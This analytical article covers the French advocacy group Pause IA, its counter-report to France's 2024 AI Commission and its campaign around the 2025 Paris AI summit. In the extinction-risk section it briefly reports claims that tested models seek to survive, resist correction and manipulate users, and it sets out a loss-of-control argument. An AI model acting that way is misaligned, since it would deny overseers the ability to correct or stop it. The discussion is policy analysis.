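# Pause IA and its campaigns against French AI policy

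## Who Pause IA are and which French policy they oppose

Pause IA is a French non-profit association that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. It is the French branch of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members believe that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, that the companies racing to build one will not stop voluntarily, and that governments must therefore stop them. This has put the association in conflict with the French state, which sees AI mainly as an economic opportunity the country must not miss. Its main targets have been a report that the AI Commission, an expert body, delivered to President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024, and the AI Action Summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

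### Founders, members and money

PauseAI's accounts of its French branch give no founding date, but the branch probably formed between late 2023 and the Paris summit. Maxime Fournes, its best-known figure, joined the international movement in November 2023, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Pause IA's *Presentation Document*, a planning page for a conference on the eve of the summit, already calls the group the "French branch of Pause AI" and names Fournes and his co-founder Gilles Bréda as its two contacts.

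Fournes used to work in the field he now wants to restrain. He says he spent about ten years in deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI, and he has also worked in quantitative finance. In an interview in Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of a Belgian quarterly critical of capitalism, he says he became uneasy in 2020, when he began to think that very powerful models might arrive in five or ten years instead of a hundred. He took a sabbatical and concluded that things could go very wrong unless somebody deliberately steered the technology. PauseAI dates his change of mind later, after the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022. He acted on a forecast, and neither account mentions a quarrel with an employer or an abuse he had witnessed. He then worked for the movement full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building the French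 branch, before becoming head of PauseAI in December 2025.

There is no record of how many members the association had during its campaigns of 2024 and early 2025. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds, da Rui and Fournes report that by about June 2026 it had more than a hundred paying members, staff on its own payroll and ten local groups launched since the previous December. These are the movement's own figures, and it had reason to present itself favourably, but they still describe a small organisation. The French branch's budget is also unrecorded, but it was probably small, since PauseAI as a whole, in more than fifteen countries, had run on less than $600,000 since 2023. PauseAI offered a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000 when it advertised for a French director in *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*.

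According to the same advertisement, the director works alongside the French association's board but answers to PauseAI's organising director. Chapters run their own campaigns and make most of their own decisions, da Rui and Fournes explain, but they adopt common positions that they may add to but not contradict, and PauseAI can withdraw the right to use its name. Pause IA can therefore choose its French targets, but it shares its central demand with the other chapters.

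### What a pause would mean

The pause would apply to general-purpose models more powerful than today's, known in the industry as frontier models. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI and most future systems would stay legal. Fournes distinguishes systems by their purpose. People could keep using current systems and researchers could keep working, but developers would stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at or above human level on every dimension of intelligence that recognised tests can measure. They would instead build specialised systems for medicine, science or education, whose behaviour people can audit and predict. Fournes also wants compulsory authorisation for any training run above a certain threshold of computing power, but he does not name the threshold. A regulator would need one, because a company can present almost any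 large model as a step towards better medicine.

In the Gresea interview, Fournes sets two conditions for resuming work on AGI, rather than a date. Researchers would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, and demonstrate that they had solved it. Societies would also have to settle who controls such a system, how to share wealth once human labour is no longer necessary, and how to prevent an unprecedented concentration of power. PauseAI (2026), in a description of its own structure, makes a weaker demand. It wants a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, so that legislation has time to catch up. Diplomats could conceivably write such standards within a few years, but Fournes's conditions might take generations, because he also believes that nobody has a clear route to solving alignment even in the distant future. People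 who support PauseAI's demand may therefore not have agreed to the longer pause that Fournes wants.

Governments would enforce the halt by treaty and by controlling computer chips. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* argues that states could track specialised processors much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of them and their supply chain depends on a single company at several points. It says that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, only TSMC can manufacture the most advanced chips, and only NVIDIA designs the best processors. The claim about NVIDIA is too strong, since Google trains its models on chips of its own design, but TSMC makes those chips too, so the bottleneck remains.

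Pause IA cites precedents as proof that states can agree on such things, including the Montreal Protocol, under which emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by more than 99 per cent, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The biological weapons convention is a weaker precedent, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. A treaty on AI would have to detect that kind of cheating.

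Pause IA's position on who must take part in a pause has shifted. In the undated *La faisabilité d'une pause*, the group suggested that a halt in the United States, or even in California alone, might be enough at first, because China and everyone else seemed far behind. By 2026 Fournes said that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to bring about a worldwide moratorium, and he and da Rui ruled out any unilateral pause. The march that Pause IA called in Paris for 14 November 2026 followed the same logic. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that its route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

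France is not one of the two indispensable signatories on this account, but it has the standing to convene other governments. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a treaty needs a government with enough clout to do this, and they cite Britain, which held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. France hosted the summit in 2025.

Fournes insists that none of this makes the movement hostile to technology, or to AI as such. He says many members are technologists who judge each kind of system by its benefits and risks, and that they oppose the race to AGI. The movement also treats damage to property as violence, and immediately bans anyone who jokes in its forums about destroying a data centre. These positions reflect both conviction and tactics. Da Rui and Fournes list being mistaken for Luddites among the ways their movement could fail, and Fournes observes that parliamentarians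 do not receive people they associate with sabotage. The distinction between opposing AI and opposing the race to AGI is real, but it may not reassure everyone, because the movement would accept the assistants that most people now mean by "AI" but not their more powerful general-purpose successors.

### The argument from extinction risk

The demand rests on an argument about control. Fournes says that engineers train modern AI systems rather than build them part by part, so they do not really know what a system has learnt or how it will behave in a new situation. Tests already show models seeking to survive, resisting correction and manipulating users. A machine with human-level ability would in practice surpass humans, since it would run day and night, process information perhaps fifty times faster and exist in as many copies as its owner liked. People would gradually delegate all their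 decisions, and if the system's aims then differed from theirs, they could no longer correct the error. Fournes cites an average estimate among AI safety researchers of about 30 per cent for human extinction, and adds that even a tenth of that would justify an unprecedented mobilisation. This last argument is sounder than the 30 per cent figure itself. PauseAI applies that figure to "very bad outcomes, like human extinction", a wider category, reports individual estimates from 2 to 97 per cent, and concedes that people who enter the field are likely to be worried already. Among AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14 per cent and a median of 5. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who coordinated the international safety report that Fournes recommends, is more hopeful than Fournes about solutions. He told Fortune (2026) that his latest research points to a technical fix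 for the biggest risks and has raised his optimism "by a big margin".

The best-known French sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and for years led AI research at Meta. LeCun has long argued that language models lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He adds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will choose the goals of future machines and build in limits, much as they made jet engines safe by refining them over decades. He thinks heavy rules on research would hand the technology to a few large firms and smother open-source work. His low opinion of language models has become less convincing as they have taken on longer and harder tasks. His argument about goals does not depend on that opinion, and it directly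 contradicts Pause IA, whose whole case is that engineers cannot yet reliably give a system goals. Other French critics object less to the prediction than to the attention it takes away from other problems. Noyon (2026) writes in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* that they find AGI a vague notion and think talk of apocalypse distracts from the financial bubble, the deskilling of work, the footprint of data centres and military uses of AI. Noyon shares this view but admits to doubting whether these critics can dismiss the danger. Fournes replies that regulators who attend only to present harms will always be legislating for the models of three years ago.

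### The policy Pause IA opposes

LeCun also sat on the AI Commission, whose advice Pause IA later attacked. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne created the commission in September 2023 and gave it six months to advise the government on how to make France one of the leading countries in AI. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation and growth, and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. Its members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder.

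While the Commission was working, France took two positions abroad that are in tension. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, it signed a declaration with more than two dozen other governments and the European Union. The declaration recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentions problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. It does not mention extinction and imposes no obligations. Pause IA can fairly cite it as an official admission that the danger is serious, but not as an endorsement of a pause.

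Later the same month France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which was then in its last weeks of negotiation. The three governments circulated a paper arguing that the risk lies in the uses of AI and not in the technology. They proposed that developers of the underlying models should follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their systems, with no penalties at first. France took this position because it was worried about Mistral, then a few months old, and about Europe's chances of having any AI developer of its own.

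France got only part of what it wanted. Under the compromise of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any dangers found and report serious incidents. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but France accepted the text in February 2024.

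Fournes supports the Act as a first step but calls it insufficient. He objects that it classifies AI by use rather than capability, which he compares to regulating cars by their colour instead of their power. This criticism fits what France asked for in November 2023 better than it fits the final law, which includes a computing threshold as a rough measure of capability. His objection that the Act sets no ceiling is stronger, because a developer who crosses the threshold takes on duties but does not need permission to train the model.

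The Commission delivered its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, on 13 March 2024. It made 25 recommendations and put the cost at about €5 billion a year for five years. The Commission wanted a training and awareness programme for the whole population, a €10 billion investment fund for AI companies, more computing capacity in France, easier access to personal data, including health data, and lighter administrative rules for public AI researchers. It also proposed a World AI Organisation, but it meant international governance to accompany rapid development, and nothing in its programme would have stopped a company from training a larger model. Pause IA answered with a counter-report.

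Macron then chose Bouverot, one of the two people who had signed the Commission's plan for French growth in AI, as his special envoy for the Paris summit. This series of international summits had begun at Bletchley with a focus on safety. Governments often ask people who write a report to carry it forward, and the appointment is not evidence of bad faith. But it gave the report's priorities a direct path into the summit's agenda, and Pause IA treated the report and the summit as a single target.

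## The counter-report against the AI Commission

Pause IA called its rebuttal *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a parody of the Commission's title, which used the word "ambition". Four main authors wrote its 96 pages in about 400 hours of volunteer work. The Commission had far more resources. Two weeks after it delivered its report, its co-chairs, Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, appeared before OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology assessment office. According to the minutes, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (OPECST, 2024), Bouverot said that fifteen experts and fifteen rapporteurs had heard more than 600 people, consulted about 7,000 through an app and met in full session every Friday.

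Four volunteers could not repeat that work, so they looked for mistakes and omissions in the result. An English draft of their summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, lists seven criticisms of the Commission: that it ignored the warnings of most AI experts, failed to anticipate near-term progress, left out the whole field of AI safety, distorted evidence to support its optimism, played down risks it had itself identified, disregarded the precautionary principle, and fell short of the rigour of comparable foreign reports. The appeal to precaution has moral rather than legal force, because the French constitution applies the principle only to environmental damage.

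Pause IA must have released the counter-report between late May 2024 and the Paris summit of February 2025, but the exact date is uncertain. The counter-report compares the Commission's work with the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published on 17 May 2024, and its draft summary mentions an upcoming summit "in early 2025". Pause IA probably finished it before the end of January 2025, when the final version of the international report replaced the interim one. The Commission had submitted its own report long before then.

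### What the experts endorsed

Fourteen experts reviewed the text, with different levels of support. Four validated the whole analysis, eight gave looser support that allowed them to keep reservations, and two vouched only for the part on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on social networks. Pause IA asked none of them to endorse its recommendations, so their signatures lend the analysis some authority but do not amount to a call for a new Commission. The draft summary said that "[X] recognized experts" supported the work, with the number still to be filled in. Putting "14" there would overstate what most of the reviewers agreed to.

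Five associations also supported the counter-report. One of them, CeSIA, a Paris non-profit for AI safety research and training, had corrected parts of the text. The counter-report recommends that the government consult CeSIA. This is a little awkward in a document that attacks other people's conflicts of interest, but France had few organisations specialising in AI safety, so any list of those worth consulting would probably have included it.

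### Extinction risk

The Commission discusses fears about AI in a section called "Faut-il avoir peur de l'IA ?" ("Should we be afraid of AI?"). In the official English version, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the chapter containing this section is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". Pause IA objects to a phrase in the executive summary, where the Commission dismisses "the horror scenarios put forward by some" and states that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity".

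Pause IA's draft describes this as mockery with no scientific justification. The tone is dismissive, and the executive summary offers no argument for the claim. But the claim covers only the systems of early 2024, and hardly anyone thought those could end humanity. The warnings concern more capable systems that companies are trying to build. The Commission rejected a claim its critics were not making, and readers could easily think it had answered the critics' warnings.

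Pause IA also says the Commission made a factual error in a footnote by confusing two documents from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The May statement does not ask for a pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A reader who mistakes it for the pause letter will not learn that the people building the most powerful models had publicly acknowledged the danger.

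The counter-report is also careless. A single page of its draft summary describes the experts whom the Commission supposedly ignored as "a significant portion of AI experts", then as a majority of AI safety experts, and then as a majority of AI experts in general. The first two descriptions are defensible, but the third is doubtful. PauseAI's own figures put AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of very bad outcomes at 5 per cent. It is reasonable to find that figure alarming, but it does not show that most of these researchers have issued warnings.

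The draft goes further, saying the Commission judged every risk by past capabilities, as if progress were about to stop. That is wrong as stated. The Commission warns French companies that competition will become more dangerous as AI systems grow "more accessible and more powerful", and it devotes a section to whether to prepare for an AI smarter than humans. It also suggests AI could speed up innovation enough to raise the economy's growth rate permanently. Aghion told parliament that AI can improve itself and automate some of the work of producing ideas.

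Pause IA could have made a better argument from these passages. People who fear a loss of control often start from the same possibility, that AI will help build better AI faster than anyone can check it. The co-chairs took self-improvement seriously as a source of growth but did not ask whether people would remain in control of the process.

The charge that the Commission ignored AI safety also needs qualifying. It proposed a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards and decide how to audit AI systems, and it wanted France to become a pioneer in evaluating them. Safety researchers want both, but the Commission had different reasons. The harms it names are stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, breaches of copyright, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few countries or companies. An auditor looking for these would not necessarily test whether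 a model resists correction.

Nobody mentioned extinction during the co-chairs' 95-minute hearing on 26 March 2024. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator presiding over OPECST, wanted the public to hear less science fiction, and cited mass unemployment and miraculous growth as examples of fantasy. Bouverot called the Commission's attitude "optimisme raisonné" (reasoned optimism). She added that society had noticed some dangers of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Pause IA reasons in much the same way, but Bouverot was talking about social and environmental harms.

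### Jobs

Pause IA disputes the Commission's account of AI's effect on employment. On page 44 of the French text, the Commission describes existing studies as inconclusive, and on page 45 it speaks of a "positive effect". It also cites estimates of 5.1 per cent and 30 per cent for the share of work AI could replace. Pause IA objects that the Commission mentions the higher figure but ignores it in reaching a favourable conclusion. Its draft summary accused the Commission of openly manipulating data, but the final wording is milder.

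The milder wording is fairer. Aghion told parliament that the favourable conclusion came from the Commission's own study of a large sample of French firms, which looked back over three or four years using data from Insee, the national statistics office. Firms that adopted AI had created jobs on balance, because they became more productive and their growth added more jobs than AI replaced. Aghion also acknowledged that employment had fallen in administration and marketing at firms that used AI for those tasks, and he expected automation to threaten other clerical and commercial jobs.

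This is real evidence, but it cannot support a forecast for the whole country. A firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from a competitor, which then dismisses staff, and a study of adopters would include only the new jobs. Firms that were already growing may also be more likely to adopt AI. In addition, the study period begins three or four years before March 2024, in 2020 or 2021. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so for much of the period the firms were using older and narrower tools.

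The figure of 30 per cent does not prove Pause IA's case either, because it does not measure job losses. If AI can do 30 per cent of the work, employers may dismiss people, give them other tasks or produce more with the same staff. One estimate is nearly six times the other, so the Commission would have done better to present a range of outcomes. It did write that its forecast held "despite the uncertainties" and predict that some jobs would disappear, but a reader of the executive summary would not guess how far apart the estimates were.

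### Cybersecurity

Pause IA complains that the Commission covered AI's cybersecurity risks in only two sentences. The draft summary responds that AI already outperformed 88 per cent of human hackers in certain competitions. These competitions test real skills, but usually on prepared puzzles, while an attacker must also break into a live network and avoid detection. The figure justified a longer discussion but did not prove that a surge in attacks was coming.

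Better evidence was available at the time. Seven weeks before the Commission reported, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation.

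Two sentences now look far too few for a national strategy that recommended spreading AI through every public service. However, the British agency expected AI mainly to improve existing methods of attack, so ordinary security practice would still have helped. The Commission could have recommended such practice in 2024 without accepting any of Pause IA's beliefs about extinction. At the hearing, Senator Pascale Gruny pointed out that hackers regularly attacked local authorities and asked how small communes that keep civil registers could protect themselves, but neither co-chair answered.

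### The comparison with other countries

Pause IA compared the Commission's report with four foreign documents to show that the Commission had been less rigorous than its peers. The French report differs most from the others on loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It has one sentence on the subject and no references, while the interim *International Scientific Report* has three pages and 45 references.

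These numbers make the difference in quality look larger than it is. Governments commissioned the international report to summarise research on the safety of general-purpose AI, whereas the Commission had to produce an economic strategy. The interim report also came out two months after the French one, so the Commission could not have used it. Two of the four foreign documents are legal texts, which do not normally survey research or cite papers. A fairer test would have used national AI strategies written at about the same time.

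The single sentence is still hard to defend, because France had signed the Bletchley declaration only four months earlier. An economic strategy can leave the science of a risk to others, but the Commission could have spent a page explaining whether the declaration affected its plan to make France a leading AI power.

### Who sat on the Commission

Pause IA blames most of these failings on the Commission's membership. It counts seventeen members: nine from industry, four from universities and research, two from civil society and two unclassified, with none from AI safety. Bouverot told OPECST that there were fifteen experts, the same number that Pause IA classified. The other two were probably the general rapporteurs, who coordinated the drafting but were not members. If so, industry's share was 60 per cent, rather than the 53 per cent that Pause IA's total implies, and the mistake slightly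 understated its case.

The accusation of conflicts of interest focuses on four people: LeCun of Meta, Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google, and Mensch and O, who have ties to Mistral. The four did not stand to gain equally from the report. Besides the investment fund, the Commission proposed a tax credit for training models and public guarantees for new computing centres in France. Mistral trains large models in France and could have benefited from all of these measures, so Mensch and O had a direct interest in the recommendations.

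The case against Barral and LeCun is less clear. Aghion told parliament that American technology giants had kept innovative firms out of the market, named Google among the three companies that dominate cloud computing, and wanted to extend European competition rules to the whole AI supply chain. Google is unlikely to have wanted this. The co-chairs' views suited Meta better, because they praised open-source AI when Meta was releasing its main models for others to download and adapt.

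In October 2023 LeCun turned the accusation round, accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to lobby for rules that would protect them from competition. He also held his opinions about the limits of language models as a scientist, and would very likely have expressed them on the Commission whoever employed him. This is a reasonable defence of his sincerity, but it does not explain why the government appointed the best-known French sceptic of extinction risk and nobody who studied that risk.

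Mensch told the Senate in testimony that people who write this kind of software always control what it produces. This is wrong about language models, whose developers routinely discover behaviour they did not intend. Because he testified after the Commission had reported, his testimony is good evidence of what he believed but weak evidence of how he influenced the Commission's text.

O's position was the most delicate, because he had been digital minister until May 2022. He publicly warned in the autumn of 2023, while he sat on the Commission, that the EU's AI Act could kill Mistral. Pause IA points to restrictions that the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique, the French transparency authority, placed on his work after he left government. The authority reviews former ministers' private work for three years, which covered all of O's time on the Commission, and commonly forbids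 them to lobby former colleagues. Serving on an advisory body at the prime minister's invitation is not obviously lobbying, so the restrictions do not by themselves show that O broke a rule, but they make it odd that the government chose him to advise it on an industry in which he had a financial stake.

Conflicts of interest can explain why the Commission wanted to subsidise model developers, but they explain its neglect of extinction risk less convincingly. The senators and deputies who questioned the co-chairs did not work for Meta or Mistral, and they did not raise the subject either. They asked about investment, health data, the French language, schools and rural areas. Given its economic mandate and the mood of French politics in early 2024, the Commission would probably have written a similar report even without the four members whom Pause IA singles out.

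### The four demands and the Commission's silence

Pause IA ended the counter-report with four demands. It wanted a new membership for the Commission, with wider expertise and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted urgent consultation of AI safety experts, followed by an addendum to the Commission's report on the risks it had ignored. Finally, it called for a citizens' convention, in which a panel of ordinary people drawn by lot hears experts and makes proposals. France had already held such conventions on climate policy and the end of life.

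The draft had called only for an informed public debate. Replacing this with a citizens' convention made the demand more distinctive, because the Commission had already recommended continuous public debates on AI, including "AI cafés" where people could try out the technology. Those debates were part of a plan to help the population adopt AI, whereas a citizens' convention could have considered whether France should pursue the most powerful systems at all.

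The government did not appoint a new Commission. The demand came too late, since the members had already completed the task Borne had appointed them to do. At the hearing, Bouverot had asked whether the Commission could do follow-up work, perhaps every six months, and Senator Christine Lavarde replied only that its members could take an interest in what became of their report. No addendum seems to have followed, and the government appears never to have called a citizens' convention on AI. The demand for consultation came closest to being met, because France set up an institute to evaluate AI systems in early 2025, although Pause IA cannot show that its counter-report led to this.

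The Commission appears never to have answered the counter-report, so the co-chairs' best defence is the case they made to parliament before Pause IA published it. Aghion argued that countries which stood aside from earlier technological revolutions had fallen behind economically and come to be dominated by others. He said France risked having no AI companies of its own while its existing firms lost ground to foreign competitors. This is a serious objection to France slowing down alone. It is much weaker against an international pause, which the co-chairs did not discuss, because France's competitors would have to stop too.

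## The campaign around the Paris summit of February 2025

Pause IA wrote its counter-report with the Paris summit in mind. The wider movement had long hoped such meetings would lead to a treaty, since governments have to meet before they can negotiate one. At Bletchley Park, France had offered to host the next full summit in November 2024. It later moved the date to 10 and 11 February 2025 and chose the name AI Action Summit. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* complained that France had dropped safety from both the summit's name and its focus.

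The Paris summit's name is weak evidence by itself, because the smaller AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 didn't have "safety" in its title either. PauseAI had better reason to worry about Bouverot, the French envoy, who had dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared AI with calculators. It called her an "AI-sceptic", which is misleading because she doubted the danger of AI rather than the technology itself.

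### The agenda

PauseAI's call to demonstrate, *Next International Protest*, said that the organisers had given "very little time to AI Safety". It listed the summit's subjects as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the same five themes, of which trust in AI is the closest to safety. The summit's three objectives were greener AI, effective and inclusive governance, and access for many users to "independent, safe and reliable AI", though "safe" there describes a product in everyday use.

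How much time safety received is less clear. PauseAI had heard that it would be one of five tracks, and a fifth of a summit would not be "very little". But the ministry described the challenges of AI as reliable information, basic rights and accessibility, and those topics could easily fill a track on trust. The week around the summit also included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend, a business day and about a hundred side events. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* announced an official side event for the morning of 11 February, where CeSIA planned two hours on what national AI safety institutes could offer governments. PauseAI was right about the organisers' priorities, although safety did have a place in the week, mostly outside the main hall.

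### Three demands and a petition

PauseAI asked the delegates to work on treaties and regulations to counter "serious and existential risks" and rein in the companies racing to build more dangerous systems. It also asked them to plan international bodies that could enforce those treaties and to compare what each country could contribute to safety.

A government could have accepted all three demands without stopping any training runs, so they were easier to support than a pause, the movement's central aim. They were still ambitious for a two-day meeting. In *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, PauseAI's New York branch hoped that delegates would "vote to enforce AI safety at an international level". The summit included no such vote; leaders at these meetings sign or decline a text that their diplomats have negotiated beforehand.

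The petition came from the international movement rather than from Pause IA. It called on the organisers and national delegations to make safety the focus of this summit and later ones. In *Thanks for supporting our petition*, Vinje (2025) wrote to the signatories from Norway on 4 February and directed them to the protests. Neither a signature total nor a reply from the organisers has been found.

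### The planned forum and the draft treaty

Pause IA proposed a full day of talks and round tables in Paris on 8 or 9 February, with the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI". It wanted at least ten partner organisations and more than 200 participants, including politicians, officials, researchers and specialist journalists. Young researchers would compete with their own projects. Pause IA would also present its "international treaty project", probably a literal translation of *projet de traité* (draft treaty).

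When Pause IA wrote this plan, it had not set a date or confirmed an auditorium. It intended to film the talks, but no recording, final programme or press report of the forum has surfaced, and neither has the text of the treaty. Pause IA may have cancelled the event or held a much smaller one. The lack of a recording makes a full-scale forum unlikely.

Even a successful forum would have come very late. The summit's organisers had been running working groups since the summer of 2024, with more than 800 participants from companies, research and non-governmental organisations. Proposals that Pause IA finished on 8 or 9 February would have reached the delegates only a day or two before the summit opened.

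### The protest in Paris

Paris was the first of 18 places in 16 countries where PauseAI announced protests for 7 to 11 February. The announcement gave no meeting place, time or speaker for the Paris event. No independent account of the event has been found, so its turnout, slogans and any police presence are unknown, and it is not certain that it took place.

PauseAI's *About Us* lists the February protests among the group's milestones. It describes a global action larger than the one before the Seoul summit, with Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo taking part for the first time, but does not single out Paris. Kenya was not among the 18 places announced, so the final list must have differed from the plan, and the announcement is weak evidence that any given protest took place.

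A Paris protest in February would probably have drawn a few dozen people at most, judging by turnout in other cities. Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* reported that around 20 people gathered in London's Parliament Square on the Sunday before the summit, where Joseph Miller, one of the hosts, complained that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". PauseAI Australia's event page, *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)*, records 13 attendees. About 60 people took part in a London protest in June 2025, which PauseAI described as its biggest yet.

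There is no clear record of earlier Paris protests by the group either. PauseAI's published list of its actions up to February 2024 includes London, Brussels, San Francisco and New York but not Paris, though one entry, for October 2023, is listed only as "International protest". Before the Seoul summit, PauseAI organised protests in thirteen countries. It names six of them, and France is not among those six.

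Other people protested against the summit in and around Paris, and they could easily be confused with Pause IA. On 7 February, students from an anti-industrial assembly blocked a building of the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences. They wanted to stop classes that in their view celebrated technological development, according to the Assemblée Générale Anti-Industrielle Parisienne's *Des membres de l’AGAIP bloquent l’EHESS* (2025). They also called a rally for 9 February at the Grand Palais, the summit's venue. Pause IA insists that it is not against technology, so it had good reason to avoid being associated with such a group.

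### What governments signed and what investors promised

The summit ended with the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), on sustainable and inclusive AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts the number of signatories, China among them, at 61. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) quotes their pledge to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But the risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was to information integrity. They did not repeat the Bletchley language about catastrophic harm and problems of control, and they proposed neither a treaty on such risks nor a body to enforce one.

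The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's non-binding text on inclusive AI. *13 February 2025* (Coste, 2025) collects press reports of the refusals and of Vice President JD Vance's speech, which set out an "America First" approach to AI. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American refusal was bad news for a movement that wants a treaty between Washington and Beijing, because a government that would not sign a non-binding text was unlikely to negotiate a ban on training larger models.

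The funding announcements were much more concrete than the declaration. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, including a €50 billion partnership with the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion plan for the EU, a quarter of it public money. A new foundation called Current AI, which supports open AI tools and public-interest projects, started with €400 million. Macron said in a keynote quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit*, "We want to accelerate, we want to reduce the gap".

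On 5 February a deputy twice asked Bouverot what had become of the recommendations in the AI Commission's report. She answered that the government had already taken up some of them and that she hoped others would be carried out at the summit and afterwards.

### The organisers' defence

Bouverot gave that answer at a hearing of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). The other two speakers were a Google lobbyist and an adviser at the foreign ministry. Bouverot said the organisers had tried to make AI more concrete with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and had a clear economic goal of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. She also argued that people who understand AI and try it out come to see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks, instead of science fiction.

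Using a tool can dispel vague fears about it. But her argument has the same gap as the Commission's report, because using a chatbot every day doesn't show whether a much more capable successor would accept correction.

The deputies did not press her on the point. Only Julien Nocetti, the foreign ministry adviser, mentioned existential risk, and only to describe a contest between "techno-optimists" and "alarmists". Jean-Paul Lecoq, of the Communist-led group, came closest to the idea of a pause. He recalled that an ethics commission had curbed cloning and asked whether a similar body could limit the use of AI, particularly in weapons. Google's representative replied that the national ethics committee was already working on AI and that Google thought constantly about limits.

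Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, defended the summit before the same committee on 18 March. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she said that France had invited countries from around the world, and not only those that develop the best-known models, because the technology should not be left to a few large companies. This is the organisers' best argument, because most countries will use AI that others have built, and a host who wants them to attend has to discuss what matters to them. The Bletchley summit had admitted only about a hundred people.

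Chappaz also claimed that the summit had put "la question de la sécurité" at the heart of the discussion, even without the word "safety" in its title. The French word *sécurité* covers both protection against attackers and the safety of the technology itself. She was answering a question about terrorists and organised crime, and went on to speak of fighting criminals on equal terms. That is a legitimate concern, but PauseAI had accused the organisers of neglecting the safety of the technology itself.

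### Outside verdicts

Several observers outside the campaign agreed that the emphasis had changed. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, called the turn towards competition and growth a significant change in AI policymaking. CSIS took "action" in the summit's name to mean the adoption of AI. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, hosts a summit report that called Bengio's international safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a meeting that "looked to tools not rules".

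Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who worked for SaferAI, a French non-profit concerned with AI risks, were harsher. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, they called the summit a setback for managing those risks. They noted that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", while the organisers sidelined the hundred scientists behind the safety report.

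Their most damaging point is that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French programme included no session to follow this up. PauseAI's three demands did not mention such a session, though it would have been easy for the hosts to arrange and would have embarrassed any company that had broken its word. The movement took up broken promises four months later, when it protested outside Google DeepMind.

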